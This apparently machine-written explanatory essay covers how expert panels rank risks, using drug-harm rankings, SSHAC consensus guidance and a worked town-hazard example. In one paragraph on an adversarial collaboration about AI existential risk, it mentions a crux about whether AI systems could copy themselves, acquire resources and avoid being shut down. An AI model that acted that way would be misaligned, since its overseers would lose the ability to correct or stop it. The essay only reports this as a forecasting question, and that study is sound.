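The two sets of overall scores correlated at 0.993. The panels disagreed most about crime. The British panel gave crack 80 for crime and the European panel gave it 20. Because the panels also weighted crime differently, it contributed about 8 points to crack's overall score in Britain and less than 1 in Europe.

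### The critics and the reply

In *The concept of drug harms*, a sociologist's comment on the British study, Cohen (2010) welcomed the challenge to existing drug laws but doubted that experts could score harms that nobody had measured. Even drunk driving, which police can detect by testing drivers' blood, varies by town and by day of the week, and harms such as "loss of relationships" have no comparable test. Cohen also argued that a drug's harm depends on who takes it, how much and in what circumstances, so a score for the drug alone has little meaning.

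He also anticipated the later European result. He wrote that even if different panels produced similar rankings, they might all be thinking of the same conspicuous users and repeating popular perceptions, which in Miller's terms would be epistemic misfortune.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, called attempts to rank drugs by a single measure "fundamentally flawed", arguing that one number hides kinds of harm that cannot be compared. In the British results, for example, alcohol's 72 points consisted of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, while crack's 54 consisted of 37 and 17. Harm to others made up 54% of the total weight. If the panel had given it less than about 31%, and kept the other weights in proportion, crack would have come first. No data could settle which weight is right, and van Amsterdam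 and colleagues agree that weights are purely a matter of judgement.

In a 2011 reply to Caulkins and colleagues, Nutt defended an earlier ranking, from 2007. He conceded that it "ain't perfect" but argued that it was good enough to be useful, and that drug laws already reduce each drug's harms to a single point on a scale (Medical Xpress, 2011). That is a fair defence of using the ranking in place of a cruder legal classification, but it doesn't answer Cohen. A ranking can improve on the law and still reflect things experts share other than knowledge.

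Caulkins and colleagues proposed including benefits, legal status and interactions between drugs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues replied that this would solve some of the problems but would be very hard to do. They suggested consulting the public about the weights.

### What the match between the panels shows

The European study does fairly well on calibration. The organisers explained all 16 criteria, and the experts accepted them without changes. But it remained somewhat unclear how far a score should reflect the number of users. A drug that kills one in 10,000 of its 10 million users causes 1,000 deaths, while one that kills one in 200 of its 100,000 users causes 500. The first does more harm to the country, although the second is 50 times as likely to kill a user. The experts also could not reach a Europe-wide consensus on heroin, khat, GHB and methamphetamine, because use of these drugs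 varies so much between countries. The single overall scores don't show this.

The panel was only partly diverse. It included toxicologists, epidemiologists, addiction workers and policy makers from across Europe. But the committee behind the British ranking chose the experts from its own network, and two of the 40 had been on the British panel. Nutt and Phillips explained the method to the experts but did not score any drugs themselves.

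The study is weakest on consilience. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence is lacking for most of the drugs on most of the criteria. The second panel also used the same criteria and much the same procedure as the first, so it was more like a repeat of the first panel than an independent check on it.

A further reason for doubt is that the panels gave exactly the same score in 293 of 320 cases. They differed in only 27, or 8.4% (the published figure of 6.4% appears to be a slip). Some exact matches were inevitable, because the worst drug on each criterion automatically scored 100 and some drugs cause almost none of a particular harm. But shared knowledge explains similar scores much better than identical ones. Two panels that both knew heroin was deadly could easily have scored it five points apart. The organisers did not brief the European experts on the British scores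 beforehand, but the British scores may still have influenced the European ones, for example through people who remembered them.

The match therefore shows that the British result did not depend on a few eccentric members, and that the procedure gives repeatable results when closely connected organisers run it. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking is correct. An earlier comparison between British raters and a separate Dutch group, which used a somewhat different and simpler procedure, found a lower correlation of 0.87. This figure may be more informative, because the shared method explains less of the agreement.

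Reusing a method makes differences between countries easier to interpret. Bonomo (2019) chose a similar method for Australia so that the results would be comparable. However, a match between rankings is weaker evidence that they are true when they were produced by similar methods.

A newer American panel of 17 experts, three of whom had lived experience of drug use, got partly different results. The panel rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, according to Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026), while the European panel's only exception was alcohol. The results may differ because the harms themselves differ between America and Europe, or because the panels judged the same harms differently.

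Evidence from outside the panels would help readers decide how much of the ranking to believe. The World Health Organization attributed about 3.3 million deaths worldwide in 2012 to alcohol, or 5.9% of all deaths. That supports ranking alcohol high for total harm, but it doesn't help decide whether khat should be 15th or 17th.

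## When should a panel aim for consensus, and what should it report otherwise?

Whether a panel should try to agree depends on why its members disagree. If C means something different by "serious", or has not seen the town's flood records, talking it through can resolve the disagreement and improve the ranking. If C has a different theory of how power cuts spread, or cares more than A and B about lost income, pressing for agreement would hide a difference the council needs to know about.

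### Five sources of disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on public arguments about AI risk, classifies the two sides' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A risk panel needs a fifth category, occasion noise, because experts may also differ by chance. The planner can check for all five, starting with the easiest.

To find unclear terms, the planner can ask each expert to explain a colleague's reasoning back to that colleague. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) recommends this in its 1997 guidance on using experts to assess earthquake hazards, written mainly for American nuclear sites. When the committee separated the sources of disagreement in its own workshops, it found that experts had disagreed on several points without meaning to. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." Experts also sometimes only appear to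 agree because they use the same words for different things. Agreement on terms is always worth seeking, but it isn't evidence about the hazards. According to Goossens and Cooke, people can remove ambiguity by settling what words mean, but only observation removes uncertainty.

The planner has to ask for the ranking twice to detect occasion noise. Discussion is a poor remedy because experts may end up defending answers they would not give again. Averaging each expert's repeated answers works better. Among the factory analysts who judged the same hazards five months apart, their own inconsistency accounted for very roughly 70% of the disagreement. Averaging two rounds would halve the part due to inconsistency and so reduce total disagreement by about a third.

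If experts may have seen different evidence, the planner can ask what each relied on, circulate all of it and let them rank again in private. Agreement is a sensible goal here, since all the evidence concerns the same town. The planner should still keep the first rankings, because experts who have read the same documents may make the same mistakes. SSHAC accepts this risk. It considers fully independent experts virtually impossible to find and prefers a panel whose members have all seen all the evidence, partly because that makes it easier to justify giving them equal weight.

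Experts with the same documents can still have different causal models, or beliefs about what leads to what. Conditional questions reveal these differences. Suppose A and C agree on the chance that the river floods the substation, but A thinks the power would then be off for a day and C thinks two weeks. Their disagreement is about the grid. If nobody can test the point soon, the panel should report a ranking under each model. Experts who prefer rival models may still agree on how much weight each deserves. In SSHAC's workshops, participants differed over which model of ground shaking they would use if limited to one, but they assigned remarkably similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

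To see whether values explain a disagreement, the planner can hold one expert's scores fixed and vary the weights. Expert A scored the town's hazards for deaths and disruption. On A's scores, flood comes first if deaths count for less than 40% of seriousness, and epidemic comes first if they count for more. No weighting puts cyberattack first, because flood outscores it on both. Expert C, who ranked cyberattack first, must therefore disagree with A about the hazards themselves or be counting something that A left out.

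Experts have no special authority over how to weigh deaths against disruption. If their rankings differ because they weigh the two differently, the panel can show the council which hazard ranks first under each weighting and leave the choice to its members, whom the town elected to make such decisions.

### A disagreement that discussion did not settle

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, explored the limits of this method with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance at 20%. The sceptical group,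 mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that events would settle by 2030. For each crux, they forecast the answer and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

An example from the town shows how to use such forecasts to measure the value of a crux. Suppose C puts the chance of a week-long power cut in the next five years at 20% and A puts it at 2%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Next month, engineers will test the substation's backup.

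| | Expert C | Expert A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the backup fails the test | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of a long power cut if it fails | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| Chance of a long power cut if it passes | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

On average, C and A put the chance that the backup fails at 30%. The expected gap after the test is therefore 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 9 = 12 points. The test should close a third of the gap, although the gap would widen slightly if the backup failed.

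The AI cruxes were much weaker. One of the best was expected to close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap. A prominent crux was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The discussions did not move either group substantially towards the other.

If the best questions about the next few years explain so little of the disagreement, most of it must concern later events or more general assumptions. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. Because these forecasts are fairly close, the groups may disagree largely about how soon AI could do such harm. The comparison is imperfect, though, because this question covers more outcomes than the first.

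The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. The groups also differed in profession, which makes it hard to separate their beliefs about AI from their forecasting habits. But a government that received both groups' estimates and the list of cruxes would be better informed than one that received only the midpoint, about 10%, because neither group believed anything close to that figure.

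### What one answer offers and what it hides

A council with one budget has to make one decision, and if the experts do not combine their views, someone less qualified will. Goossens and Cooke add that a decision-maker who follows a single expert can be accused of favouring whichever interests that expert's view suits. Looking for a neutral expert does not solve the problem, because experts have jobs and reputations to protect, and they would disagree even if they had nothing to protect. An agreed ranking gives the council some protection from that accusation. If each expert knew something the others did not, the agreed ranking may also use more evidence than any individual's list.

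SSHAC accepts a consensus as credible if the experts have exchanged all their information and the result reflects what each of them believes. Its main worry is that the result may instead reflect negotiation and strong personalities. A group whose task is to agree may also avoid discussing its differences and so understate its uncertainty. SSHAC therefore considers agreement on a technical question convenient when it happens, but not a goal.

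The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation doses in 1956 had a practical reason to agree, since a safety limit has to be one number. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) examines how they weighed the benefits of consensus against those of reporting accurately how much they disagreed and about what. He notes that experts may publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted" while masking their disagreement. A panel can also jointly accept a position without masking disagreement, for example by recommending one dose and publishing each member's own estimate beside it.

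Consensus may also become less useful as a field matures. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC had already established the general credibility of climate science, and that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus. In their view, the IPCC's emphasis on expected outcomes fixed certain numbers in policy-makers' minds, and the search for consensus could exclude or play down more extreme possibilities.

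Sea level was the main example. The IPCC's 2007 projections of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model well. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise. The omission alone does not settle this dispute, since a panel under no pressure to agree may also leave out what it cannot calculate. Either way, an engineer designing a sea wall needed to know that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit.

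*Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter about the IPCC, contrasts this complaint with one from political philosophers, who say that consensus undermines good science by hiding legitimate disagreement. That harm can last for decades, as it did with stomach ulcers.

### Four kinds of consensus

Before SSHAC wrote its guidance, competent specialists using much the same data sometimes reached very different estimates of how often strong earthquakes would shake a given site. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a summary by SSHAC's members, concludes that these differences often came from the procedure rather than the science. Part of the problem was that nobody had made clear what the experts were supposed to agree on.

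SSHAC distinguishes four possibilities. The right-hand column applies them to how long the town would be without power if its substation failed. A and B expect one to two days, and C expects 10 to 14 days.

| Type | What all the experts accept | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same model or value | Everyone expects two days |
| 2 | The same probability distribution, as their own belief | Everyone sees the same chances of a short and a long power cut |
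| 3 | A distribution that represents the panel | Two-thirds of the probability is on 1–2 days and one-third on 10–14 |
| 4 | A distribution that represents all informed experts | The weight on 10–14 days depends on how many grid engineers would share C's view |

SSHAC aims for Type 4, which it thinks may be the easiest to reach because nobody has to give up their own opinion. Each expert first gives a personal estimate and its uncertainty, then estimates what the whole scientific community would say if it had seen the same evidence and joined the same discussion. C could reasonably answer that most engineers would expect a shorter power cut than C does.

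For Types 3 and 4, the panel has to report the whole distribution. The Type 3 distribution averages about five days, which falls in the gap between the two views. A council that bought fuel for five days would have far too much if A and B were right, and would run out less than halfway through the power cut if C was right.

Type 4 also changes how an analyst treats an outlier. SSHAC defines an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the others' and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 and an outlier puts it at 1 in 100. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the other four experts' estimate. A negotiated consensus would probably drop the outlier's view altogether. SSHAC instead considers how common the view is among all the field's experts. If only one in a hundred holds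 it, the analyst can give it a weight of 1% instead of 20%. The average is then about 1 in 9,100, and about nine-tenths of that still comes from the outlier's estimate.

Experts may not know what their whole field thinks. The US National Academies reviewed the guidance favourably overall, but doubted that experts could judge the informed community's view on every relevant issue. More fundamentally, how many people hold a view does not show whether it is right. In 1970, an accurate survey of stomach specialists would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers almost no weight.

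In later guidance, published in 2018, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead says that analysts should represent the range of "technically defensible interpretations" and leave out a view they consider indefensible rather than give it a small weight. By this standard, C's view belongs in the result if C can defend it, even if no other engineer shares it. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on who decides what is defensible. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, and relies on detailed records and independent reviewers who follow the project from start to finish. It also warns that ranges tend to be too narrow, partly because people underestimate their uncertainty and partly because experts may consider only published models.

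### Agreeing on a method before seeing the result

In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) describe SSHAC's approach as a census, because it surveys the views in a field. They contrast it with political consensus, in which each interest group supplies the same number of experts and all the experts have equal weight. Their own goal is what they call rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a method for combining the experts' judgements, such as weighting experts by their answers to test questions, and commit to it before they know what result it will give.

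Nobody has to adopt the result as a personal belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to show that the method broke some requirement of good science that the parties had overlooked. Cooke and Goossens require that reviewers can see all the data and reproduce the result, that the analyst checks experts' judgements against known facts, that the method encourages honest answers, and that nobody prejudges the experts. If no relevant test questions exist, as may be the case for a cyberattack on the town, they advise settling for one of the other two goals.

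Committing in advance to a way of combining rankings is useful even without test questions, because different methods can give different results from the same rankings. *A Hybrid Distance-Based Ideal-Seeking Consensus Ranking Model* (Tavana, LoPinto and Smither, 2007) gives an example in which seven members of a committee at the Kennedy Space Center each ranked five projects. Project 3 had the best average rank, just ahead of project 4. But four of the seven preferred project 4 to project 3, and two methods based on such pairwise preferences put project 4 first.

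The town has the same problem. On the first occasion, average ranks put cyberattack third. If the planner instead lets the majority decide each pair of hazards, the order is fire, flood, epidemic, cyberattack and power failure, which puts epidemic third. A and B outvote C on most pairs, whereas C's first place for cyberattack counts heavily in the average. Both methods are defensible, but if the council can afford three projects and sees both results before choosing a method, its members can pick whichever one funds the project they already wanted.

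Advance agreement makes the procedure fairer, but it does not correct a mistake that the experts share.

### What to report about the town

On the first occasion, the average ranks put fire first, flood second and cyberattack third, with epidemic and power failure tied for fourth. Cyberattack comes third even though C ranked it first, A fourth and B fifth. No expert's own ranking matches either this order or the majority order.

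The planner could report the individual rankings instead. In this table, each expert's two numbers are the ranks from the first and second occasions.

| Hazard | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Interval for the panel's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 1–4 |
| Fire | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1–2 |
| Epidemic | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 3–5 |
| Cyberattack | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 1–5 |
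| Power failure | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3–5 |

The intervals come from the 27 panels that a bootstrap can draw from the three experts' first rankings. Each hazard's interval leaves out the most extreme result at each end. Cyberattack could come anywhere from first to last, depending on who is on the panel, so its third place in the average means very little. The intervals are too narrow, however, because they don't include occasion noise. When the experts ranked the hazards again, epidemic came second on average, which is outside its interval of 3–5.

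The table also shows the two camps, although the larger has only two experts. Over both occasions, A and B together rank flood and fire joint first, epidemic third, and cyberattack and power failure joint last. C ranks cyberattack first, power failure second and fire third, with flood and epidemic tied for last. Unlike the average, each of these rankings is a view that somebody could defend to the council.

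How much the disagreement matters depends on the budget. If the council can afford one project, A would choose flood, B fire and C cyberattack. Each made the same first choice both times, so asking again would not help. If the council can afford two projects, C's choices don't overlap with A's or B's on either occasion.

With three projects, the problem is much smaller. A and B both choose flood, fire and epidemic, and their changes of mind between occasions no longer matter because they only reordered those three. C chooses cyberattack, power failure and fire. Fire protection is on every list, so the council can fund it without settling anything else. It could then wait a month for the substation's backup test before spending the rest.

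When the US Department of Homeland Security compared threats as varied as terrorism, smuggling and invasive species, a ranking alone could not show whether even the top and bottom risks were materially different (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016, *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*). The department added a step that converted the ranking into a scale of relative size, and used it to reach a consensus on which risks stood out. The town's planner could ask each expert how many times worse their first hazard is than their third. If C answers 1.2, the council loses little by C's standards if it funds fire protection before cyber defence, but if C answers 20, the same choice could be a serious mistake.

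A chart can show uncertainty without suggesting an exact order. *Strategic risk appraisal* (Dagonneau, Rocks and colleagues, 2017) reproduces one that British officials used for 12 environmental risks, including flooding and foot and mouth disease. Each risk is an ellipse on a grid of likelihood and severity, and a larger ellipse means more uncertainty. Where two ellipses overlap, the order of those risks is doubtful.

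Even then, the experts' range may be too narrow. Dagonneau and colleagues compared experts' assessments of the 12 risks with assessments drawn from published research. The two differed significantly in only 8 of 36 comparisons, but some risks had as few as three experts, so the tests could easily have missed real differences. For environmental harm, the experts' answers covered a narrower range than the research did. The planner should therefore check published studies for outcomes more extreme than any that A, B or C mentioned, and add those outcomes to the report.

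The report should also give each expert's reasons and say what evidence would change their mind. C might write that one substation supplies the hospital, the water pumps and the fire station, and that a successful test of its backup would move cyberattack down the list. A council member who knows nothing about power grids could then ask when the engineers last tested the backup.
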